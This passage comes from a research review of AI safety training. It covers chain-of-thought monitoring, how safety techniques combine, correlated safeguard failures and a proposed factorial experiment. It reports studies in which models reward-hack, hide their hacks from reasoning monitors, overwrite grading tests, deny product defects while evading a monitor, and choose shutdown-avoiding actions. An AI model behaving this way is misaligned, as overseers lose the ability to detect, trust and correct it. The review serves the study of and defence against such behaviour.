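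Cheng quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while hacking-related wording in the reasoning fell by 61%. This is the run mentioned earlier, in which the share of unmentioned hacks rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

These percentages have different bases, so they are easier to compare as counts. If the features track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks rose from 11 to about 46, while hacks mentioned in the reasoning fell from 89 to about 80. An overseer who counted only the mentioned hacks would have seen a fall of about 10% while the total rose by about a quarter.

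Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly level in that run, which is the best evidence that the penalty on the reasoning, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the fall.

One small run can show that this happens in a leading developer's own training pipeline and not only in experiments built to produce it, but not how large the effect usually is. The penalty may not have caused the increase in hacking, because reinforcement learning often increases hacking without any penalty on the reasoning. The reasoning still mentioned nearly two-thirds of hacks at the end, so monitoring had become weaker but not useless. Dragan and Popa gave the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. That policy seems sensible even on this limited evidence, because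 reading the reasoning is easy and the check is hard to replace.

### Rewarding reasoning for being informative

A rule against penalising reasoning protects monitorability but does not restore it once it is lost. The obvious way to restore it is to reward the model when a monitor reading its reasoning judges correctly. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work found only limited and inconsistent gains from this. The method also requires labels for the misbehaviour, which developers do not have for problems they have not thought of.

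Anwar and colleagues instead reward reasoning that makes the model's own output easier to predict. The quantity they want to raise is the mutual information between reasoning and output, meaning how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output for somebody who already knows the prompt. For each prompt $x$, the model writes $n$ pairs of reasoning $z_i$ and output $y_i$, and each pair earns

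$$r_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\,\log\frac{p_{ii}}{(p_{i1}+p_{i2}+\cdots+p_{in})/n}$$

where $p_{ik}$ is the probability that the model gives to output $y_i$ after prompt $x$ and reasoning $z_k$, and $|y_i|$ is the length of the output in tokens. The top of the fraction is how likely the output is after its own reasoning, and the bottom is how likely it is, on average, after the reasoning from all $n$ attempts. Take a yes-or-no question with two attempts. If "yes" has a probability of 0.9 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after the other attempt's, the average is 0.5 and the reward is $\log(0.9/0.5) \approx 0.59$. If "yes" has a probability of 0.5 after both, the reasoning reveals nothing and the reward is 0.

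Training treats all rewards above the 75th percentile in each group as equal, so the model gains most by improving its least informative reasoning. It also adds a term that limits how far the outputs that follow a given piece of reasoning can move from the original model's. Mutual information does not measure whether a person can understand the reasoning, so without this limit the model could raise its reward by giving words new meanings that only it can use. The added term penalises this but does not rule it out.

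The researchers tested the method on models whose reasoning had already become less useful. One was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they had trained on small coding tasks to pass visible tests while avoiding detection by a monitor. They then checked its programs against hidden tests. In the table, gamed answers are programs that passed the visible tests without solving the task.

| Training | Gamed answers | Genuine solutions | Gamed answers the monitor caught | False alarms |
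|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Full method | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| No limit on output changes | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward for longer reasoning | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

The share of all answers that were gamed and undetected fell from about 85% to about 17% after the extra training. Most of that improvement came from the model cheating less, because the monitor still missed over 60% of the remaining gamed answers. Anwar and colleagues distinguish revelation, in which the model does the same thing and describes it, from replacement, in which it switches to a different way of reasoning and behaving. Their training objective rewards both equally. Replacement dominated in this experiment because the starting model could already write correct code when its reasoning called for it.

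A second test used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, playing a customer-service agent. Synthetic documents had taught it to deny product defects and had described a monitor that would read its reasoning. The training then cut denials from 55.6% to 24.5% of cases involving a defect, and a monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining denials, up from 39.5% before. The denial rate was still above the original model's 0.7%.

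The third test began with training for shorter reasoning, which saves money but leaves out steps. An AI judge's monitorability score for GPT-OSS-120B on hard science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered 56% of the loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics it recovered only 24%. Simply rewarding longer reasoning did about as well here, so this is the weakest evidence for the method.

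Models with undamaged reasoning also became easier to monitor. Anwar and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, and measured how well a monitor could predict from part of its reasoning whether the answer would be safe. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe answers, rose by about 5 to 11 percentage points on three benchmarks with the stronger of two monitors. A linear probe on the model's activations also improved by 3 to 9 points. Training on the reasoning made an interpretability tool more accurate in this case, although neither the monitor nor the probe was used in the training.

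Because of that last fact, the argument about training on a check applies only partly to this method. Training optimises the reasoning but not any monitor's verdict on it, so developers can still use a monitor as a held-out check. However, the formula does not directly reward a model for admitting to consistent faults, which are probably the ones an overseer would most want to know about. If a model takes the same shortcut on every attempt at a prompt, admitting to it does not help to distinguish one output from another.

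In an earlier paper, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), Anwar, Bakker and other colleagues proved that some mutual information between a model's reasoning and its output is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient, because a monitor may fail to extract that information. They also have not yet shown that the gains survive further training or hold up when a model tries to evade its overseers.

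### Losing the check without grading it

A model's reasoning can stop being a reliable check on its behaviour even if developers never score that reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reported this, and *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* gives an example from toy environments. When the researchers penalised a model for mentioning in its output that it had cheated, it also stopped mentioning this in its reasoning, even though the fact was relevant to the task.

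The KL penalty in RLHF may have a similar side effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that models trained with such a penalty still learned to hack, but their reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. This is plausibly because the penalty favours text that the original model would have written, and the original model seldom wrote about hacking. Removing the penalty has a drawback, though, because models trained without it showed more broad misalignment. This conflict between a standard part of RLHF and monitoring a model's reasoning is more direct than any in the theory of process supervision.

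Capability may matter more than either. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) studied how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control what its reasoning contains, as two proxies for monitorability. Models could do more without written reasoning if they predicted text better before post-training or had certain architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the reasoning. OpenAI calls the proxies imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. The post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence for the link between text prediction and unwritten reasoning.

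The evidence on reinforcement learning is less consistent. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models controlled their reasoning poorly, and that more post-training was associated with less control. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* found that training on outcomes alone can improve monitorability early in training, but only with suitably varied data. The trend in released models is less encouraging. OpenAI's own tests, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, found that the reasoning of its Astra model contained less incriminating information about misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did.

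These findings are relevant to the invented coding example, where the penalty and the bonus for correct steps worked only as long as the model had to write down a shortcut to take it. As models get better at unwritten reasoning, this will be true less often. Grading the chain of thought will then become riskier, and the chain of thought will become less informative even if it is not graded.

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) makes the stronger claim that some of this loss is unavoidable. It studies the odd, seemingly nonsensical language that appears in reasoning after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It proves that this training allows unlimited drift from ordinary language, whereas supervised fine-tuning does not, and that constraining the drift also constrains expected reward. In its experiments, drift appeared when models learned tasks the base model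 could not do. The paper concludes that developers at the frontier cannot improve monitorability during such training without harming performance.

The theorem does not contradict Anwar and colleagues' results, because it concerns strange language, whereas they measured how well the reasoning predicts the output. Reasoning in perfect English can be misleading, and a monitor may learn to follow reasoning that looks odd. The theorem also proves that a tradeoff exists but gives little indication of its size. In the compression experiment, the extra training preserved or improved accuracy on a general-knowledge test and on competition mathematics. But Anwar and colleagues ran it as a separate stage, after the training that caused the damage, and none of their models was learning tasks at the frontier. If later capability training undoes the gains, developers will have to repeat the stage each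 time or leave it until last.

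## What happens when several safety techniques are applied to one model?

If later training can undo earlier gains, developers need to test techniques in sequence as well as individually. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) is the most systematic study of this, and covers three ways of changing a finished model. Knowledge editing replaces individual facts, such as those that are out of date. Machine unlearning tries to remove knowledge, in this case knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm. Compression reduces the computing resources a model needs, either by pruning, which sets some weights to zero, or by quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits. The researchers tested 417 combinations of these methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B.

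None of the study's 417 combinations includes RLHF, constitutional AI, process supervision or training on a probe. The study is still useful here because it provides a way to score combinations and shows how much the order of techniques can affect the results.

### How to score a combination

Each method has its own score between 0 and 1, such as how reliably an edited model gives the new facts. Let $a$ be a method's score when developers apply it first and another method second, and let $b$ be its score when they reverse the order. Kolbeinsson and colleagues define two measures:

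$$\text{Order-free error} = 1 - \max(a,b), \qquad\quad \text{Order sensitivity} = |a-b|$$

Order-free error is the shortfall from a perfect score in the better of the two orders. Order sensitivity is the difference that the order makes. (The formula in the paper has a minimum where this one has a maximum, but the paper's description and results only make sense with the maximum.)

For example, suppose editing scores 0.60 when developers edit before compressing and 0.80 when they compress first. The order sensitivity is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20, and the order-free error is 1 − 0.80 = 0.20. The two happen to be equal here, but if editing first had scored 0.50, order sensitivity would have been 0.30 and order-free error would still have been 0.20.

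Some methods have an adjustable strength, such as the percentage of weights that pruning removes. For these methods, the researchers plot the score against the strength for each order of application. Order-free error is then the area above whichever curve is higher, and order sensitivity is the area between the curves.

Neither measure isolates interference. An order-free error of 0.20 means that editing and compression together score 0.80 in the better order. If editing alone also scores 0.80, compression does not lower the score in that order, but if editing alone scores 0.95, compression lowers it by 0.15. Order sensitivity can also be low when a method performs badly, since a method that scores 0.05 in both orders has a sensitivity of zero.

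### Why the order of two methods can matter so much

The table gives some of the edit-success results for Llama 3 8B, with pruning at 25% of weights and quantisation at 4 bits. The last two columns are calculated from the two measures, so they may be off by 0.01 because of rounding. MEMIT is a purpose-built editing method, while fine-tuning and LoRA train the model on the new facts.

| Editing method | Combined with | Order-free error | Order sensitivity | Score in better order | Score in worse order |
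|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | AWQ (quantisation) | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| MEMIT | Wanda (pruning) | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Fine-tuning | GPTQ (quantisation) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuning | RMU (unlearning) | 0.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Fine-tuning | Gradient difference (unlearning) | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| LoRA | Gradient ascent (unlearning) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

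Gradient difference and fine-tuning look incompatible when applied in one order and almost perfectly compatible in the other. RMU, which disturbs the model's internal representation of the unwanted material, has the same purpose as gradient difference but hardly interferes with editing in either order. So whether unlearning is compatible with editing depends mostly on the unlearning method. Gradient ascent, which just makes the unwanted text less likely, damaged the model so badly that Kolbeinsson and colleagues consider it unsuitable for combining with any other technique.

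The best order also varied. Edits generally survived better if the model had already been pruned, while unlearning generally worked better before compression. On a four-choice test of hazardous knowledge, where guessing scores 25%, unlearning by gradient difference combined with a second pruning method reduced accuracy to 28% in the better order and 50% in the worse one. With quantisation, it was better to edit first when using GPTQ but to quantise first when using AWQ.

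Compression tended to weaken both editing and unlearning, and more severe compression tended to weaken them more. This matters for safety training because developers compress most models before deploying them, so a safety behaviour they measured in the full model may be weaker in the version people use.

Tests of general ability mostly did not detect these effects. For instance, the order in which MEMIT and Wanda were applied changed edit success by 0.24, but MMLU scores were the same to two decimal places.

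The researchers suggest that editing and unlearning may have combined well partly because the edits were to ordinary facts unrelated to the hazardous knowledge. RLHF and constitutional AI often score the same response to the same prompt, so their effects are harder to keep separate. Unlearning showed similar patterns on two other models, Mistral 7B and Yi 1.5 9B, but the patterns for editing with compression varied more.

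### Do earlier and later safety training add up?

Some experiments combine safety techniques. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether what a model reads about AI during pretraining affects its behaviour after safety training. They pretrained language models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 550 billion tokens. For one model they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and act well. For another they added documents in which AI systems act badly, and for a third they filtered out most discussion of AI.

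All the models then received the same post-training, supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The researchers tested them on scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned but useful to an AI with its own aims, such as avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Pretraining data | Before post-training | After post-training | After post-training, with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless |
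|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 13% | 9% |

Tice and colleagues call alignment pretraining a complement to post-training, and they are right in the sense that its effect survived post-training, though the gap between the first and last models shrank from 36 points to 22. The two techniques together did much better than post-training alone but slightly worse than alignment pretraining alone, because post-training raised the last model's rate from 9% to 13%. The researchers attribute this rise to the post-training data, which dealt mostly with misuse and toxic language rather than the power-seeking and deception in the test. Developers still can't skip post-training, since it also teaches a model to follow instructions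 and refuse harmful requests.

In the third row, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI started out worst, but after post-training it did better than the model trained on ordinary data. This may be because bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that already represents it clearly. Timing also mattered. When the researchers added the bad examples only in the last 1% of pretraining, the model chose the misaligned action 74% of the time before post-training and 46% of the time afterwards. Measuring each stage separately could not have predicted these results.

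O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) discuss a similar puzzle in *Deep Ignorance*. Other researchers had found that removing toxic text from pretraining data sometimes made models less robust to attack after safety fine-tuning, perhaps because a model has to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. If so, filtering can interfere with fine-tuning, even though both have the same goal, by removing text that fine-tuning needs. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this applies to tendencies, such as toxicity, but not to precise technical knowledge, which they filtered out successfully.

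The synthetic documents in Tice and colleagues' experiment covered the same scenarios as the questions in the table, although the gap was also large on questions with no matching documents (29% against 10% after post-training). Adding the documents lowered average scores on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 points. The researchers trained each model once, and their post-training included neither constitutional AI nor reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The experiment therefore shows only that one kind of early safety training can survive one kind of later training in fairly small models.

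*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports a related benefit. It compares two versions of a model, one trained on safety data at the end of pretraining and the other on ordinary web data. Both then went through the same fine-tuning and DPO. DPO weakened refusals in both, but less in the version with safety data, which refused less often than the other before DPO and more often afterwards. Someone choosing between them after fine-tuning alone would therefore have picked the wrong version.

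Two training stages with the same aim can also reinforce each other. *Think-Reflect-Revise* (2025) trains a vision-language model to check its answers against a safety policy, much like the self-critique stage of constitutional AI. The average share of safe responses under attack rose from 43.9% to 90.2% with supervised fine-tuning alone, and to 81.6% with reinforcement learning alone. On the attack where reinforcement learning alone performed worst, 59.5% of responses were safe, compared with 90.5% for fine-tuning alone and 97.0% for both together. This is probably the easiest case for combining techniques, because both stages train the model towards the same behaviour.

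### What can comparisons between released models show?

Controlled experiments are expensive, so some researchers compare finished models instead. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran 46 tests on 121 language models and grouped the results into nine scores, including safety alignment, resistance to jailbreaks, privacy and willingness to answer harmless questions. They then calculated how strongly the scores correlated across models.

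Privacy was nearly independent of the other eight scores. Its correlations with them averaged 0.13 in absolute value, and six were not statistically significant. A developer therefore has to test privacy separately, because good results elsewhere don't reliably predict it. Deniz and colleagues go further and conclude that standard safety alignment does not address privacy. But one of the two significant correlations was between privacy and safety alignment, at 0.38. They treat a correlation of similar strength, −0.39 between resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless questions, as evidence of a real tradeoff, so by the same standard the link between privacy and safety alignment matters too.

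A correlation across models cannot show that one safety technique harmed another. The models differ in size, data, developer and intended use, and any of these differences can produce a correlation.

| Model | Resists jailbreaks | Answers harmless questions |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious developer, before | 80% | 70% |
| Cautious developer, after | 90% | 75% |
| Permissive developer, before | 40% | 90% |
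| Permissive developer, after | 50% | 95% |

The technique improved both scores for both developers' models. Across the four models, however, the scores have a correlation of −0.88, because the cautious developer's models resist more jailbreaks and answer fewer harmless questions with or without the technique.

A correlation near zero is also weak evidence that techniques don't interfere with each other. If safety training lowered privacy scores by 10 points in every model, the correlations would stay the same, because shifting every model's score equally doesn't affect correlation. Most of the models in such a study have had some form of preference training, so the correlations would not reveal a harm that they all share.

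Comparisons between successive models from one developer have a similar problem. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the overall score rose by 3.8 points while the privacy score fell by 21.7. This is a good reason not to rely on an overall score, but OpenAI changed far more than one technique between the two models.

Deniz and colleagues also compare models built from the same base, which gives better evidence of cause and effect because it rules out many of the differences that confuse the wider comparison. They looked at distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. A version of Llama 3.1 8B distilled from DeepSeek's R1 scored 2.6 for robustness to adversarial changes in wording, against 56.9 for the original. The versions differ in training data as well as method, so the cause of the drop is uncertain. A different distillation method lowered robustness moderately on Llama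 and raised it on Qwen2.5-14B, which suggests that a result about compatibility on one base model may not hold on another.

### Do compatible techniques fail in the same cases?

To judge which techniques are likely to fail together, Dung and Mai compared seven of them against seven failure modes, meaning conditions in which a technique has a real chance of failing to provide safety. Besides the techniques described earlier, they considered three others:

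- Weak-to-strong generalisation uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model.
- In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, and a stronger AI then learns from the combined result.
- Scientist AI is a proposal for a system that explains and predicts but does not act.

In the table, "yes" means that Dung and Mai think the technique is prone to the failure.

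| Technique | Too costly to adopt | Extreme or sudden gains in capability | Deception early in training | Collusion between AIs | Emergent misalignment | Checking a task is nearly as hard as doing it | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback (as in constitutional AI) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
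| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

RLHF, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation take few resources to apply but share most of their failure modes, because all three start from a pretrained model and rely on someone who can judge its outputs. By this analysis, adding AI feedback to RLHF addresses none of RLHF's five failure modes. Adding representation engineering addresses three of them, but not early deception or dangerous generalisation. Both are hard to catch by testing, because the model can behave well during training and badly later.

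Process supervision is not one of the seven techniques. It would probably depend on reliable judges, as RLHF does, though a single step is often easier to judge than a whole answer.

Some of these judgements are debatable. For example, the table marks iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but according to the accompanying text it may be prone to both. The table also attaches no probability to a "yes", so it cannot show how often two techniques would fail together. Both may be vulnerable to deception but fail on different deceptive models.

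### How much protection does a second layer add?

The effect of shared failures is easy to calculate for two safeguards that each fail with probability $p$. If the correlation between their failures is $\rho$, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If two techniques each fail with probability $p = 0.1$ and their failures have a correlation of 0.5, both fail with probability $0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.09 = 0.055$, or 5.5%, compared with 1% if the failures were independent.

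| Correlation between failures | Both fail | Second safeguard fails, given that the first has failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second safeguard cuts the failure rate by a little less than half, while an equally reliable independent one would cut it by 90%. An independent safeguard that failed 55% of the time would work as well as the correlated one. This supports Dung and Mai's view that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique with different weaknesses to a more reliable one with the same weaknesses.

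The failures of two safeguards can be correlated even if the safeguards work by different mechanisms. Suppose that 90% of cases are easy and each safeguard fails on 5% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each fails on 55% of those. Each safeguard then fails on 10% of all cases. If their failures were independent overall, both would fail on 1% of cases. But even if their failures are independent within each group, both fail on 3.25% of cases, because the hard cases are hard for both.

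Measurements of AI systems have found strong correlations between failures. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested filters that screen an AI agent's actions. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions, and 5.2% were missed by both, where independence would predict 1.1%. An AI judge and a fixed set of rules, however, failed almost independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study of programs written by twelve models, in which different models failed the same tests far more often than chance would predict. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if failures were independent. Both results suggest that in constitutional AI, an AI judge may overlook the same faults that the model it trains is likely to have.

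Multiplying failure rates to estimate the combined risk works better for filters and monitors than for training techniques. A filter can block a harmful answer after the model has written it, so the model and the filter have separate chances to prevent harm. RLHF and constitutional AI both shape a single policy, so they don't provide separate chances. Combining them may make the policy better or worse, but its failure rate is not the product of two failure rates, even if the techniques have quite different weaknesses. A probe that developers keep out of training is closer to a separate safeguard.

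Training techniques can still compensate for each other's weaknesses, as O'Brien and colleagues showed by combining two of them in one model. They first filtered text about hazardous biology out of the pretraining data, which made the knowledge hard to restore by later fine-tuning. But the filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. The researchers then added circuit breaking, a form of representation engineering that trains a model to disrupt its internal processing of harmful material. This largely stopped the models from using such information, although fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking when it was used alone. Models with both safeguards resisted some other attacks better than models with only one, and did about as well on the remaining tests.

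O'Brien and colleagues also tried training filtered models on deliberately false information about the hazardous topics. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the test of hazardous knowledge. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess answers.

An attack that combined two methods defeated every model, including those with both filtering and circuit breaking. Each safeguard made up for the other's weakness when the attacks were used one at a time, so testing each attack separately would have suggested much more protection than the pair provided. Whether two safeguards tend to fail together depends on the cases they face, and an attacker can choose cases in which both fail.

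## How could combined safety training be tested?

Researchers have tested pairs of safety techniques and compared finished models, but no published study seems to have switched all four of these techniques on and off in the same model: RLHF, constitutional AI, process supervision and training on interpretability signals. A factorial experiment, which tries every combination, would fill this gap. The design below is a proposal, and its example results are invented.

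### Sixteen combinations, five runs each

Four techniques that can each be on or off give 2⁴ = 16 combinations, or arms. One arm uses no technique, four use one, six use two, four use three and one uses all four. Researchers would train each arm five times, for a total of 80 runs, with a different random seed each time. The seed fixes the order of the data and other chance elements of training.

Every arm should start from the same pretrained model, given the same supervised fine-tuning on examples without safety content. A released chat model would be a poor starting point because it has already had safety training. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, for instance, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave no harmful answers to one set of plainly worded harmful requests before the researchers trained it, so constitution training could not improve that score.

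The four switches would work as follows:

- RLHF adds a reward from human preference labels.
- Constitutional AI adds a reward from AI labels on the same prompts, so that the two techniques differ only in the judge.
- Process supervision adds a reward for each step of the chain of thought.
- Interpretability training adds a probe's reading to the reward.

Adding techniques one at a time, as developers do, would take less compute. *Rufus-Air* runs eight training stages in sequence and compares nearly all of them with the previous checkpoint. This measures how much a stage adds in that pipeline, but not how much it would add without the earlier stages. The two gains can differ. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, tested five changes to the design and training of a small language model. An extra gate in the attention layers lowered the loss by 0.019 when it was the only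 change, but made almost no difference on average across combinations of the changes.

Sengupta ran only 16 of the 32 possible combinations, chosen so that each pair's interaction could be separated from those of other pairs. Testing only half the combinations does not work as well with four techniques. Even the best choice of eight out of 16 would mix each pair's interaction with that of the other two techniques. If RLHF and constitutional AI had an interaction of +10 points, and process supervision and probe training had one of −10, the two would cancel and the experiment would show zero for both.

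### What should an arm do when a technique is off?

If an arm of the experiment skips a technique, it trains on less data than the others, and that alone could change the results. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), removing the safety data from supervised fine-tuning lowered the model's alignment score from 88.2 to 49.6, as one would expect, but also lowered its capability score from 67.4 to 59.5. Safety data may help capability, or the model may have had fewer examples to learn from.

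OpenAI researchers avoided this problem in a study of reinforcement learning on traits such as honesty and caution. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained two models with the same amount of compute, and with the same data for 95% of training. For the other 5%, one model had ordinary reinforcement learning data and the other had conversations in which it was rewarded for showing the traits. The second model did better on 44 of 53 independent evaluations. In the proposed experiment, each technique would likewise take up 5% of training, and an arm without it would spend that 5% on ordinary tasks. Even the arm with all four techniques would then share 80% of its training with the arm that has none.

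Some arms of the experiment also need a placebo control. *It's Just a Small Weapon* used reinforcement learning to reward models for answering harmful requests, and found that earlier constitution training slowed the damage. But training on a constitution without the rule against harm slowed it about as much. Without that comparison, the researchers might have attributed the effect to the rule. Here, a constitution about spelling and layout could serve as the placebo.

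Each arm should also get the same number of tuning runs. Sengupta chose one learning rate for each optimiser and used it in every combination, but notes that combinations might do better if tuned separately. Two safety techniques could likewise look incompatible only because researchers had tuned each one on its own.

### Strength and order

Testing safety training against only one amount of harmful training can mislead, because a protective effect may disappear as the harmful training continues. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, after 60 steps of harmful reinforcement learning, constitution-trained models answered 60% of harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems, while the model without constitution training answered 82%. After 120 steps, the two rates were about the same.

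In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found an even stronger dependence on the later data. They trained models on documents about a charter for dispatching trading ships, then fine-tuned them on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. In tests where the two conflicted, their largest model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%.

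The main 80 runs would therefore use each technique at the strength that works best when used alone. Researchers would then repeat the four single-technique arms and the six pairs at half and double that strength, which adds 20 arms and 100 runs.

The main arms would train all the active techniques together. To test order, researchers would also train each of the six pairs in sequence, once in each order, which adds 12 arms and 60 runs. The difference between the two orders is the order sensitivity that Kolbeinsson and colleagues measured. If a pair works when trained together but not in sequence, the schedule causes the failure, and the goals are compatible. The experiment would take 240 runs in total.

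### Six outcomes, and two roles for interpretability

The experiment would use interpretability both as a training signal, which is one of the four switches, and as a check on all 16 arms. Training on a probe can make it unreliable, so the check needs separate probes that are never used in the reward or to choose settings. Researchers would set aside several such probes before training begins, fitted to different examples and by different methods. They would then compare the accuracy of these probes in the eight arms with probe training and the eight without, to see whether training on one probe makes the others less accurate.

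| Outcome | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | Share of harmful requests that the model answers |
| Over-refusal | Share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that it refuses |
| Honesty | Share of answers under pressure that match what the model says when there is no pressure |
| Capability | Accuracy on science, coding and instruction-following tests |
| Monitorability | Share of known misbehaviour that a fixed monitor catches from the reasoning, at a 2% false-alarm rate |
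| Probe accuracy | How well the held-out probes separate known good from known bad behaviour, at the old threshold and after refitting |

Measuring the last two outcomes requires cases in which researchers know what the model did. Coding tasks with a deliberate loophole are a good source of such cases. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* provides an environment in which a small model can overwrite the tests that grade its program, so researchers can run the original tests to see whether it cheated.

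The monitors and judges that measure these outcomes should also differ from those used in training. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) does this for reinforcement learning, using one model to judge the reasoning during training and three others to assess it before and after. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Claude models produced training data, supplied rewards and scored most of the evaluations, so the researchers repeated the main results with other judges.

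Monitorability is the easiest of the six to misread. *It's Just a Small Weapon* found that monitors caught fewer of the constitution-trained models' hacks on one coding benchmark, apparently because these models hacked on tasks where cheating is harder to spot. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of hacks on tasks where cheating is easy to spot and 50% on tasks where it is hard. It will catch 82% of hacks by a model that does 80% of its hacking on the easy-to-spot tasks, but only 66% by a model that does 40% of its hacking there, even though both models' reasoning is equally informative. Researchers should therefore compare catch rates on the same tasks. They should also check that reasoning has not become easier to monitor merely by copying text. When Anwar and colleagues removed copied passages, the share of gamed programs their monitor caught fell only from 37.4% to 35.6%.

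A model's own statements cannot replace these tests. Baines and colleagues' two models gave similar answers when asked about the charter and whether they preferred following rules to making a profit, but one followed the charter in 90% of conflicts and the other in 13%.

### How to measure an interaction

Let $Y_0$ be an outcome with neither of two techniques, $Y_A$ and $Y_B$ the outcome with one of them, and $Y_{AB}$ the outcome with both. The interaction is

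$$I_{AB} = Y_{AB} - Y_A - Y_B + Y_0$$

It is zero if adding B changes the outcome by the same amount whether or not A is present. The table gives two possible sets of results for harmful compliance.

| Techniques | Diminishing returns | Interference |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40% | 40% |
| A only | 20% | 20% |
| B only | 25% | 25% |
| Both | 15% | 30% |
| Interaction | +10 points | +25 points |

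A alone reduces harmful compliance by 20 points, and B alone reduces it by 15. If the effects added up, using both would leave harmful compliance at 5%. In the middle column it is 15%, so the interaction is +10 points and the effects are less than additive. The pair still beats either technique alone, so a developer should use both. This result is common because B cannot fix a response that A has already fixed.

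In the last column, adding B to A raises harmful compliance from 20% to 30%. This is interference, because the developer would do better to use A alone. To show interference, researchers therefore have to compare the pair with the better of the two techniques, as well as find a positive interaction.

The size of an interaction also depends on the scale. Percentages cannot fall below zero, so a second technique has less room to help. Log-odds, $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, have no such limit. The four rates in the middle column become −0.41, −1.39, −1.10 and −1.73, and the interaction is about 0.35. With no interaction on this scale, both techniques together would leave 11% harmful compliance. The shortfall is then 4 points, compared with 10 under the additive prediction. The interference in the last column appears on both scales, because 30% is worse than 20% on either.

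The choice between the percentage-point and log-odds scales matters most when both techniques work well. In *Think-Reflect-Revise*, supervised fine-tuning alone cut unsafe responses from 56.1% to 9.8%, and reinforcement learning alone cut them to 18.4%. Adding the two reductions in percentage points predicts an impossible rate of −27.9% for the combined model, so even a model with no unsafe responses would have an interaction of +27.9 points. Adding the effects in log-odds predicts 1.9%. Researchers should report both scales and decide beforehand which one they will base their conclusions on.

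For Tice and colleagues' post-training and alignment pretraining, the interaction in misaligned choices is 13 − 35 − 9 + 45 = +14 points. The pair did 4 points worse than alignment pretraining alone, which would count as interference. But the error bars cover only different prompt wordings. If repeated runs varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two single runs would have a standard error of 2.8 points, so a 4-point difference would be weak evidence.

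### Interference or an ordinary side effect?

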